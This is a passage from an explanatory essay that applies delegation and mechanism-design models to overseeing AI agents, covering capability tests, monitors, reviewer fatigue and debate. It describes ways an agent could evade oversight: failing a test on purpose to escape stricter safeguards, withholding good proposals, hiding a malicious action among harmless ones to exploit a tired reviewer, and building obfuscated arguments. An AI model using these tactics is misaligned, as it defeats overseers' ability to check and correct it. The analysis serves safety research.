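| The weaker | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| The stronger | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The test works perfectly when the weaker agent is the more biased one. A high score earns a looser cap, so the stronger agent has an incentive to do its best. The weaker agent would also like the looser cap, but it can't score high enough to get it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias falls as capability rises, an overseer with a reliable test does as well as one who knows the agent's capability and bias exactly.

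When the stronger agent is also the more biased one, the overseer would like to give high scorers a tighter cap, but the stronger agent can avoid it by failing the test. Both agents then end up with a cap of 0.8, and the overseer does slightly worse than she would without the test. Several AI companies make safeguards stricter as measured capability rises, and an agent can escape this kind of rule by scoring low. To remove the incentive to fail, the overseer must never give low scorers a looser cap than high scorers. She also doesn't want to give high scorers a looser cap, because the stronger agent would misuse it, so she sets the same cap for everybody. Bergemann and colleagues show that this holds whenever bias rises with capability, so the overseer does no better with evaluation than with the best common cap.

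Bias could also rise and then fall as capability increases, for instance if moderately capable agents were the most misaligned. The overseer should then treat a range of moderately capable agents alike and loosen the cap for agents with scores that only a very capable agent could reach.

The second row of the table suggests a use for throttling that Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss. An overseer who could be sure of getting the weaker agent would lose only 0.010. She can't infer this from a low score, because either agent can produce one. But a developer who builds the weaker agent, for example by leaving things out of its training, doesn't have to rely on the score.

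Nobody knows which row describes real AI systems. Hanson disputed the claim that abler agents are more dangerous delegates. That claim is close to saying that agents' bias rises with capability, and there is little evidence for it. Bergemann and colleagues assume the overseer already knows how bias and capability are related. Their good result also depends on a test that weak agents can't pass by other means. A weak and heavily biased system that has seen the answers during training can get a high score, and with it a loose cap.

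### An agent whose bias is unknown

Bergemann and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which the overseer knows that the agent can do anything but doesn't know its bias. She might offer the agent a menu of permitted sets and hope that its choice reveals how biased it is. This fails for much the same reason as the test. The more biased agent wants the looser cap, which is the one she least wants it to have.

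They prove that a single cap does at least as well as any such menu, provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap itself. If the bias has mean *m* and variance *v*, the best cap is

1 − √(*m*² + *v*).

Increasing the variance of the bias therefore lowers the cap exactly as much as increasing the squared average bias by the same amount. If the overseer knows that the bias is 0.25, she sets the cap at 0.75. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the average is still 0.25, but the variance is 0.0225 and the best cap falls to 0.71.

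An earlier paper, *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, also finds that one cap for all agents is best, whatever the distribution of their preferences, as long as the overseer's utility is concave enough. That is, large errors must reduce her utility disproportionately more than small ones.

A wider spread of possible biases can raise or lower the overseer's expected loss, depending on the average bias. If the agent's bias is known to be 0.4, her expected loss under the best cap is 0.075. If the bias is instead 0.3 or 0.5 with equal chances, the loss falls slightly, to 0.073, because the cap limits the damage from the more biased agent while the less biased one makes good use of the options the cap leaves open. When the average bias is low, the spread increases her loss, for example from 0.042 with a known bias of 0.25 to 0.047 with an even chance of 0.1 or 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues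 conclude that making an AI system better aligned and making its aims more predictable each increase the value of the other.

### A weak monitor that sets the limits

If the overseer can't tell how biased the agent is, she might use a monitor that can. In another example in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a weak monitor sets the permissions of a stronger agent. The monitor can't do the work and doesn't know *t*, but it can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading the reasoning the agent writes as it works. The monitor may have its own bias, *w*.

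The overseer can give the monitor one of three degrees of authority. The monitor may only approve or reject the agent, with rejection leading to a fallback action of 0.5; it may choose any set of actions to permit; or it may set the agent's reward for each action. The table applies Bergemann and colleagues' formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and an agent with a bias of 0 or 0.3.

| Chance that the agent is biased | Overseer's loss if the monitor approves or rejects | If it sets permissions | If it sets rewards |
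|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

An unbiased monitor would cap the agent at 1 − *b*, as the overseer would if she could see *b*. The biased monitor sets permissions to suit its own aims. It caps the biased agent at 0.9, where the overseer would have chosen 0.7, and it forbids an unbiased agent anything below 0.2, because that agent aims lower than the monitor wants. If the monitor controls rewards, it makes every agent aim at *t* + 0.1, and the overseer's loss is always 0.01. Giving the monitor more authority thus replaces the agent's bias with the monitor's, which helps the overseer only if the agent is likely enough to be the more biased of the two. With these numbers, simple approval is best if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, and control over rewards is best above about 12%.

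In theory, the overseer can do better still. Bergemann and colleagues construct a list of reward schemes for the agent, and the monitor chooses one by reporting the agent's bias. The chosen scheme cancels the reported bias, so an honest report makes the agent do exactly what the overseer wants. Each scheme also rewards two actions far outside the useful range. After a false report, the agent sometimes takes one of these actions, and the monitor loses more from this than it could gain by lying. The overseer only needs to know a limit on how biased the monitor might be.

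The scheme looks fragile because it punishes an honest mistake in the same way as a lie. If the monitor's bias could be as large as 0.1, the extreme actions might be at 1.6 and −0.6. If the monitor then underestimated the agent's bias by just 0.05, the agent would take the action 1.6 in one case out of twenty. The overseer's loss would be about 0.022, nine times her loss from the same mistake if the extreme actions were unavailable. It also seems unwise to leave a very bad action available to a powerful agent in order to deter a monitor from lying.

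### Where the model departs from the real problem

Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized and the setting oversimplified. They consider only caps in the sandbagging example, though they report that in simulations caps come close to the best permitted sets. A larger simplification is that every action is a point on one line. Harm in these models comes from going too far along that line, so the overseer can exclude the worst actions with a single boundary.

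A spending limit protects the bakery owner from overspending, but it wouldn't have saved her roof. The engineer can turn the ventilation down for almost nothing, so the proposal that rots the roof passes any spending limit, while a sound but expensive repair might not. She could instead limit how far he may turn the ventilation down, but only if she already knew that ventilation mattered and roughly where the danger began. A computer program is even harder to place on a scale, since two programs that differ by one line may behave very differently.

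The overseer in these models, as in most of those that Carlier and Davidson reviewed, knows every action open to the agent. She also understands each one, whereas a real overseer may have no idea what a proposal would do. The overseer in the models doesn't know whether £750 is the right amount this year, but she knows what spending it means and how much she would lose if the right amount were £500. Bergemann and colleagues' general framework allows any finite list of actions, even ones that don't fall on a scale, but the overseer still has the whole list and knows what each action is worth to her in each situation.

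The models also cover only a single decision, but an agent that may spend £750 at a time can spend £7,500 in ten visits. Bergemann and colleagues note that the overseer can treat a whole sequence of actions as a single action and limit which sequences are allowed. They expect the best limits to be hard to calculate because there are so many possible sequences. The overseer would also have to know what each sequence does.

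## Accepting or rejecting proposals the overseer could not have found

A spending cap works because the bakery owner knows what every amount of money means before the engineer picks one. When she asks him for ideas, she can't list in advance the ones she will allow, because she would never have thought of some of them. But she may still recognize a good idea when he proposes it, and she can announce beforehand what she will require before accepting one.

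*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies an overseer whose agent submits one of the projects available to it. The overseer can verify what kind of project it is, but she doesn't know which others the agent could have submitted. Before the agent chooses, she commits to a set of permitted project types, and the agent then picks the permitted project it likes best.

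### Banning proposals that are better than nothing

The overseer should usually reject some proposals that are better than her fallback. The model grew out of a question about company mergers, explained in an earlier version of *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008). Suppose a competition authority cares about the sum of a firm's profits and consumers' gains. A merger with the firm's main rival would add 8 to profits and cost consumers 3, for a total of 5. A merger with a smaller company would add 4 to profits and bring consumers 3, for a total of 7. If the authority approves every merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the one with its rival. If the authority approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the one with the smaller company. But when the rival is the only possible partner, the stricter rule makes the authority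 block a merger worth 5.

The right rule therefore depends on how many projects the agent has. In an example from the 2008 version, the overseer cares only about her own payoff. Each project is equally likely to be good for her (worth 1 to her and 0.5 to the agent) or poor (worth 0.1 to her and 0.9 to the agent). If the agent has only one project, she should accept either kind, which gives her 0.55 on average, whereas banning poor projects gives her 0.50. If the agent has two, it will submit a poor one unless both are good, so accepting everything gives her only 0.325 on average, whereas banning poor projects gives her 0.75.

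She could do slightly better still by approving poor projects half the time, if a refused agent can't then propose its other project. An agent with one of each would expect 0.45 from proposing the poor project and 0.5 from proposing the good one, so it would propose the good one. This raises her average to about 0.76. But Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine anyone committing to such a lottery in practice.

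In the general model, a project is worth *u* to the agent and *v* to the overseer. The best rule permits it if *v* ≥ *r(u)*. If the overseer gives no weight to the agent's interests, *r* starts at zero and rises with *u*, so she requires a higher *v* for projects the agent likes more. When *v* = *r(u)*, she is indifferent between accepting the project and making the agent fall back on its next favorite. She has more to gain by refusing a project the agent likes a lot, because there are more possible alternatives that the agent likes less.

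Suppose *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, *v* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the two are independent. If the number of projects is random (with a Poisson distribution) and averages μ, the rule is

*r(u)* = μ*u* / (4 + μ*u*).

When the agent finds four projects on average, the overseer demands at least 0.5 from the kind the agent likes most. With forty, she demands at least 0.91, and as the average (μ) grows without limit, she permits only the projects that are best for her. An agent that finds more projects therefore faces a stricter rule. In this case the overseer also benefits from the agent's greater ability, and would even if she left the rule unchanged.

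The rule works only if she sticks to it. When the agent reports that it has nothing she allows, she will be tempted to accept a project she banned, since it is better than nothing. An agent that expects her to give in has no reason to submit anything else. Armstrong and Vickers show that if the agent has to work to find projects, the overseer may do best to permit some that are bad for her, so that the agent still has a reason to search.

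### A fixed threshold

To apply *r(u)*, she must know what each project is worth to the agent. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how well she can do if she knows only what each project is worth to her. In the paper's main model, the agent draws *n* proposals independently from the same distribution and submits one, which she accepts if its value to her is at least a fixed threshold θ.

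Suppose there are ten proposals, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her. The best of them is worth 0.91 on average. Suppose also that the agent is hostile, in the sense that it wants her to accept something but prefers whatever is worst for her. If it can choose freely, she gets 0.09. If she sets a threshold of 0.79, at least one proposal reaches it with probability 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 0.91, and she then gets at least 0.79. Her average is therefore at least

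0.79 × (1 − 0.79¹⁰) ≈ 0.72.

The actual figure is about 0.78, because even the worst acceptable proposal usually beats the threshold by a little. With a hundred proposals, a threshold of about 0.955 guarantees the overseer about 0.95, so she is better off when the hostile agent becomes ten times as good at searching.

For other distributions, Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold always gives the overseer at least half the average value of the best proposal, whatever the agent wants. The result comes from a *prophet inequality*, a bound on how well a gambler can do compared with a prophet. The gambler sees prizes one at a time and must either take each one or let it go for good, while the prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler with one well-chosen threshold can expect at least half as much as the prophet.

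The agent submits the proposal it most prefers among those that meet the overseer's threshold. A gambler who was offered the proposals as prizes in the agent's order of preference, favorite first, and took the first to meet the same threshold would end up with the same one. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so the overseer's guarantee holds whatever the agent prefers.

To prove this, suppose the overseer sets the threshold θ so that the best proposal has an even chance of reaching it. Half the time she gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her average. She also gets the accepted proposal's excess, meaning whatever it is worth beyond θ. If only one proposal reaches the threshold, the agent has no choice and she gets all of its excess. For any given proposal, the chance that none of the others reaches the threshold is at least one half, so on average she gets at least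 half the sum of all the excesses. The best proposal is never worth more than θ plus that sum, so she gets at least half its average value.

Without further assumptions, no larger share is possible. If her values and the agent's are unrelated, a threshold can guarantee about 63%. If she can also see what the submitted proposal is worth to the agent, and there are many proposals, she can get close to 75% by setting a higher threshold for proposals the agent values more, as Armstrong and Vickers's overseer does. But an overseer who knows the distribution should use that knowledge. With ten proposals, the threshold from the proof is 0.93, and she gets about 0.48 against the hostile agent.

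### What she has to know

To set the right threshold, the overseer has to know *n*, the number of proposals the agent can choose from. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much it likes what it submits. If she sets a threshold of 0.955 for a hundred proposals but the agent has only ten, there is a 63% chance that none of them will reach it, and she gets an average of 0.36 from a hostile agent. If she sets a threshold of 0.79 for ten proposals and the hostile agent has a hundred, she gets 0.80, which loses most of the possible gain from the extra search. A developer who has a model write a fixed number of answers knows *n*, but nobody can count the ideas that an experienced engineer has considered and dropped.

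The proposals also have to be independent. If all ten were versions of one idea and worth the same, a threshold of 0.79 would give her only 0.19, while accepting everything would give her 0.50.

The overseer also has to know how the values of proposals are distributed. If she doesn't, a single agent can make her do arbitrarily badly, according to *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's model, she can learn the distribution by delegating many times and adjusting her rule if the agent thinks only of the current round. A patient agent may withhold a proposal that is good for her, because once she has seen it she will stop accepting the ones the agent prefers. It benefits from seeming less able than it is, like an AI system that fails a test on purpose. If the agent cares about later rounds as much as the present one, no method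 of learning is guaranteed to bring her average loss down towards zero.

*Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) studies the case where examining a proposal has a cost for both the overseer and the agent. The guarantee of a fixed share then holds in some special cases, such as when each proposal has only two possible values, but not in general. It returns if the overseer can decide in advance how she and the agent will split the cost of examining each proposal.

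Finally, the agent must want the overseer to accept some good proposal rather than use her fallback. A saboteur that prefers the fallback to every good proposal can submit nothing, whatever acceptance threshold she sets.

### Proposals that look better than they are

So far, she has measured the value of the submitted proposal correctly. If she instead judges proposals by the gas bill alone, a high standard selects the settings that would rot the bakery's roof, because they cut the bill further than any honest proposal.

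Suppose one proposal in a thousand is a trap. It is worth −2 but looks perfect to the overseer, so no threshold excludes it. The agent prefers it to every other proposal. The other proposals are worth between 0 and 1, as before, and the overseer sets the threshold to suit the number of proposals.

| Proposals found | Least she can expect without traps | Chance of finding a trap | Least she can expect with traps |
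|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 1% | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 3% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 63% | −0.90 |

More search now helps her only up to about thirty proposals. Beyond that, good proposals have little room to improve, while the chance of finding a trap keeps growing. Results also improve and then worsen when a language model searches harder against a flawed score. If traps were a thousand times rarer, a search through a thousand proposals would find a trap only 0.1% of the time, and she could safely use the stronger agent. But she can't estimate how common traps are by looking at proposals, because traps look like the best ones.

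These numbers support throttling even if the agent doesn't get more hostile as it gets smarter. Its aims are the same in every row, but in some rows it has found something that fools the overseer.

### Paying to inspect

An overseer who can't judge a proposal by looking at it may be able to learn its value by inspecting it at a cost. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta et al., 2025) models an agent that can lie about what its proposal is worth, so an overseer who takes its word can end up with something arbitrarily bad. She can inspect the agent's proposal, inspect other options, or accept something without inspecting it.

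Suppose a dealer has a hundred used boilers. One is sound and worth £1,000 to the bakery owner, the others are worthless, and each inspection costs £10. On her own, she would inspect about fifty before finding the sound one, at a cost of about £500. The engineer knows which one is sound and earns a commission if she buys. If she promises to inspect the boiler he names and to buy nothing that fails, he gains nothing by naming a bad one, and she spends £10. His knowledge saves her about £490, even though she doesn't trust him.

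Inspection can also take more effort than it is worth, and the overseer may then do better to take a familiar option without inspecting it. So no rule can guarantee her a fixed share of the best proposal's value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instead compare simple rules with the best rule possible under these conditions. They assume that the overseer knows the distribution of each option's value to her but not the agent's tastes, and they judge each rule by how well it works when those tastes are the worst for her.

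Let *A* be the average value of the option that is best on average, and let *B* be the average value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost, or zero if none is worth inspecting. When consulting the agent has no cost, no rule can give the overseer more than *A* + *B*. She can get *A* by ignoring the agent and taking the option that is best on average without inspecting it. She can get at least *B*/2 by inspecting whatever the agent submits and applying a threshold. If *A* is less than a third of *A* + *B*, then *B*/2 is more than a third of *A* + *B*, so the better of these two policies always gives her at least a third of what the best rule would.

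A guarantee of one third is modest, and it depends on inspections that reveal the truth. A competent mechanic can inspect the boilers that well. But a closer look at the gas bill wouldn't have helped with the roof, and an inspector who didn't think of damp could have approved the settings in good faith.

### Options she has never heard of

Armstrong and Vickers's overseer doesn't know which projects are available, but she knows what kinds could exist. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies an overseer who is unaware of some of her options altogether. The agent knows more than she does about which options exist and how well each would work. The paper gives conditions under which the agent does best by leaving her unaware of options that matter.

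An example with invented numbers shows why. As in the spending cap example, the boiler needs between nothing and £1,000 of work, but the engineer now always wants to spend £200 more than it needs. Only three jobs are possible: a repair for £500, a refit for £750 and a new boiler for £1,000. The owner's loss is again the squared difference between the amount spent and the amount needed, and the engineer's is the squared difference between the amount spent and the amount he wants to spend, with all amounts in thousands of pounds.

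| What the owner knows about | What she permits | Her average loss | His average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three jobs | Repair and refit | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Repair and new boiler only | Repair and new boiler | 0.072 | 0.022 |

If she knows about all three jobs, she bans the new boiler, because the refit is good enough in most of the years when the engineer would otherwise replace the boiler. If she has never heard of the refit, she allows the new boiler, because banning it would leave only the repair and her loss would be 0.083. By saying nothing about the refit, the engineer gives up a job he would sometimes have liked to do, but he gains permission for a more expensive one. He hasn't told her anything false, and an inspection of the new boiler would find nothing wrong with it.

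In Auster and Pavoni's model, the overseer can let the agent come back later with an action she could not have described when she wrote her rules. She learns something about the situation from the agent's decision to propose it, but her limited awareness means she can draw only a coarse conclusion. She accepts many of these proposals, and both she and the agent end up better off. She would lose this benefit if she refused everything outside her original list. However, the agent still decides which new options she hears about.

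### Whoever writes the list

The owner makes the final decision in all of these cases, but the engineer often determines what it will be. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but takes some control away from the overseer.

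Suppose the engineer knows of a heating plan worth 5 to the owner and another worth 2, and he prefers the one worth 2. He offers her only that plan and two that are plainly worse. She compares the three carefully and picks the one he prefers. Although she chose freely and judged correctly, she ends up with the same plan she would have had if he had decided for her.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this distinction to companies that use commercial AI systems to support decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still have to sign off. Park adds that the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend. He compared an openly available model before and after it was trained to follow its developer's values, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances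 gave it good reason to. An option can therefore be missing from a manager's list because of a choice the vendor made, even if the system isn't scheming.

Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. These are likely to be common where people review the work of fast AI systems. A reviewer with four hundred proposals to approve in a morning has as much formal authority as one with four, but she doesn't have time to look for what is missing from each.

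Asking for more options is of limited help. Armstrong and Vickers point out that if the owner knew the engineer had exactly two plans and could easily check both, she could demand to see both and pick the better one. But she rarely knows how many he has, and he can invent a slightly worse version of his favorite to fill out the list.

A threshold gives the overseer some control over options she never sees. If she tells the engineer that she will accept nothing worth less than 4, he has to propose the plan worth 5 or earn nothing. This works only if she measures value correctly and he believes she would reject the whole list. He may reasonably doubt that she would if the boiler has failed in January and the dough is already rising.

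## What it means to understand a proposal

An overseer who accepts only what she understands has to decide what counts as understanding. Suppose the bakery's engineer writes out the settings that would rot the roof as a list of instructions, such as turning one dial to 4 and half closing a vent. The owner could follow every instruction and confirm from the gas meter that the bill has dropped as promised, and still not know that damp is collecting in the rafters.

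### Four senses of the word

"Only what the overseer can understand" could mean any of these:

- She can follow each step, meaning that she sees what it does and how it leads to the next one.
- She can foresee the consequences, at least well enough to rule out anything she couldn't accept.
- She can check a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal meets a written specification and that she can examine without redoing the work.
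- She can see why the proposal beats the alternatives.

If the overseer understands a proposal in any of these senses, she should notice if someone swapped it for a faulty one, so feeling that she understands it is not enough.

| Proposal | Can she follow each step? | Can she foresee the consequences? | Can she check a certificate? | Can she see why it beats the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
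| A chess engine's sacrifice that pays off thirty moves later | In the line it shows her | No | No | No, only that the engine scores it higher |
| A million-line proof that a computer has checked | Any one step, but not all of them | Depends on how people use the theorem | Yes | Seldom, and it seldom matters |
| A code change of 5,000 lines | Yes, given several days | In part | For whatever the tests cover | Only if she knows the program well |
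| A persuasive policy memo | Yes | Hardly | No | Only against the alternatives it mentions |

Whether a club player can check a chess engine's proposed move depends on the move. If a sacrifice forces checkmate in three, the engine can list an answer to every defense, and she can check the list on a board. If the sacrifice only leads to slightly better positions much later, no complete list is short enough for her to check. The engine can show her the line it expects, but the case for the move also depends on a huge number of other lines that it examined and dropped. If the engine beats everyone, she would still be wise to play the move, but she would be trusting its track record. That is a good reason to accept the move as long as the engine is still choosing moves to win her game.

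Proofs are the best case for certificates. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can spare an overseer from reading any of a proof's million lines. She still has to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it is what she wanted. A program proved never to divide by zero may still send her customers' addresses to a stranger. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) opposed the purely formal view of program proofs and pointed to the social process by which mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Unlike a proof assistant, people who discuss a proof may notice that the theorem is the wrong one.

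A reviewer can read every line of a large code change and run two thousand tests, and the program may still fail because two individually harmless lines interact in a situation no test covers.

She can follow the whole memo but can't certify any of it, which is close to the opposite of her position with the proof. Suppose the memo recommends closing two bus routes and running the others more often. Every paragraph makes sense, but the outcome depends on how thousands of passengers respond, and there is no specification for a good bus network. Better writing makes the argument easier to follow but doesn't make the effects easier to foresee, so it can make her more confident without helping her catch mistakes.

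To prevent harm, an overseer needs either to foresee a proposal's consequences or to have a certificate whose specification covers that harm. Understanding each step protects her only against faults within a single step, and would not have saved the roof. Understanding why a proposal beats the alternatives mostly protects her from accepting an inferior one.

### Time, tools and help

Whether a reviewer can understand a proposal also depends on how much time she has. Suppose she spends six hours a day reviewing nine code changes, which gives her 40 minutes for each. She can then understand a change that takes half an hour to understand. If the number of changes doubles, she has only 20 minutes for each, which is too little time to understand the same change.

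Something like this happened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the code.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

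| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, reviewers together commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

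The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such counts miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favorable to AI tools and set no limits on their use. Perhaps silent approval had always been enough for most changes, or the automated reviewers were good, or the faults haven't surfaced yet. We can't tell from the records, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have understood the change perfectly or may not have opened it. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the faster output but not the change in who was checking it.

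Could an overseer catch more by looking at less? Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer who tires. The result is a property of the model and not a finding about people, as Turan stresses. A guard program decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to the reviewer, whose chance of judging the ℓ-th one correctly is

*r(ℓ)* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

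She makes no mistakes on the first *C* actions and then gets steadily worse. With *C* = 25, she catches a dangerous action 60% of the time if it comes 45th and only 20% of the time if it comes 65th or later. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when she was sent every action, and 42% got through when she was sent 64% of the actions.

The improvement depends on the guard being better than chance at telling which actions are harmless. If the guard held actions back from the reviewer at random, she would always catch more by seeing more, since even a tired reviewer in this model catches one in five. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and can take breaks.

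In the same model, an agent can exploit her fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends her 88% of routine actions, fifty harmless ones are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends her 26%, the agent needs about a hundred harmless actions before the malicious one has any chance of approval.

Tools and assistants let an overseer review more in the time she has, but they also change what she relies on. If she approves a code change because an AI reviewer found no fault in it, she is relying on the reviewer's verdict, which is only as reliable as the reviewer.

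### Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking work takes much less effort than producing it, a weak overseer with some help can supervise a great deal. Paul Christiano thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

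Computer science offers some support. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that an intractable writing task can become tractable with a checker that can determine whether a partly written text can still be completed correctly.

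John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, denies that checking is easier than producing in general. He thinks many people get the idea from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, but NP includes only problems where checking is easy, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the halting problem: it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

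Christiano answered that he doesn't need to judge every possible program. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't assess, he sends it back and asks for one that is easier to understand. Wentworth replied that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems easy to understand but isn't. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that few people would feel competent to do it if missing one meant death. Christiano said that few would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of detecting cheating.

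They came closest to agreement about security holes in software. Christiano granted that a hole is hard to find, since an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he said that a hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that overseers will have other AI systems to do that. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and thought that lay readers could recognize the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that defeat them, so not having seen any is little evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as software security, where someone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by breaking in.

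A reader of this exchange noticed that an overseer can ask an AI for a flaw, fix it, and repeat until the AI reports no more, but she then has to decide whether the code is sound or the AI has missed something. One example is enough to confirm that a program has a flaw, but to confirm that it has none, she has to cover every input or trust that a helper searched well and would have told her about any flaw it found. Christiano's best evidence is about confirming flaws, whereas accepting a proposal usually requires some confidence that it has none that matter.

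It also matters whether checking a proposal is *easy* or only *easier* than producing it. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano holds the stronger view, that checking is generally easy. Wentworth thinks ordinary products count against this view, since people live with badly designed keyboards and refrigerators whose flaws they didn't notice when they bought them. A commenter replied that this matters only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the old one's flaws. That is a fair defense of the claim that checking is easier, but an overseer far less capable than her agent needs checking to be easy. If a design would take her 10,000 hours to produce and 500 to check, checking is twenty times easier, but she still can't finish it within a week. Work from a more capable agent may also be harder to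 check. In tests across twelve benchmarks, language models acting as checkers detected weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors.

Yudkowsky goes further than Wentworth and claims that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. The claim comes from *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that a powerful AI searches through options that people don't consider, so they can't foresee everything it might do. He also argues that its outputs take effect through a vast and poorly understood world, so nobody can work out the consequences by inspecting the output. He thinks people won't be able to rely on trying things and correcting mistakes, because the crucial attempt has to succeed the first time. He says that people might solve the problem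 with a century and unlimited retries, and doesn't claim that it is impossible in principle.

Christiano thinks the claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, again because of how research works in practice. The premises make a strong case that people can't foresee the consequences of a powerful plan by reading it, but they could check it in other ways. Drugs, for example, are tested on a few people and then on more, because nobody predicts their effects from the formula. A proof or a password needs no such trial, since it either works or it doesn't. The best defense of Yudkowsky's position is that trials depend on having another chance after a failure, and that an AI able to tell a trial from the real occasion could behave well until the real one. His claim is also about proposals that could save the world, and a far less powerful proposal can still be very useful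 to a hospital or a bakery.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Christiano's own work on debate led to one of the best reasons to doubt that helpers can always find the flaw. In a recursive debate, one debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The hope was that the judge could trust an enormous argument after seeing only one path through it, because an honest opponent would always challenge the claim that contained the mistake.

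In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even when both sides know it must be there. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks some number *X* and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and that it has none above. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but someone who could always tell which one could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the procedure.

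Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. They worried more about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had been studying, and it would look like an honest one. To build one, a debater picks a substantial smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods to defend almost anything.

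Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of picking the wrong one, so 98% of the time she sees 20 good steps, just as she would with an honest argument. Asking the opponent doesn't help if all he can say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. That can be a serious objection, since 1,000 independent steps that are each 99.9% likely to be right have only a 37% chance of all being right, but he can raise it against an honest argument too.

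An overseer can follow every step she looks at and still not know whether to believe the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions aren't supported by such an argument. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be right to feel 90% sure of a diagnosis and still be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. An AI system could be in the same position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the system's own reasoning may be short while the version people can judge is too long for it to produce.

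### What prover-estimator debate proves

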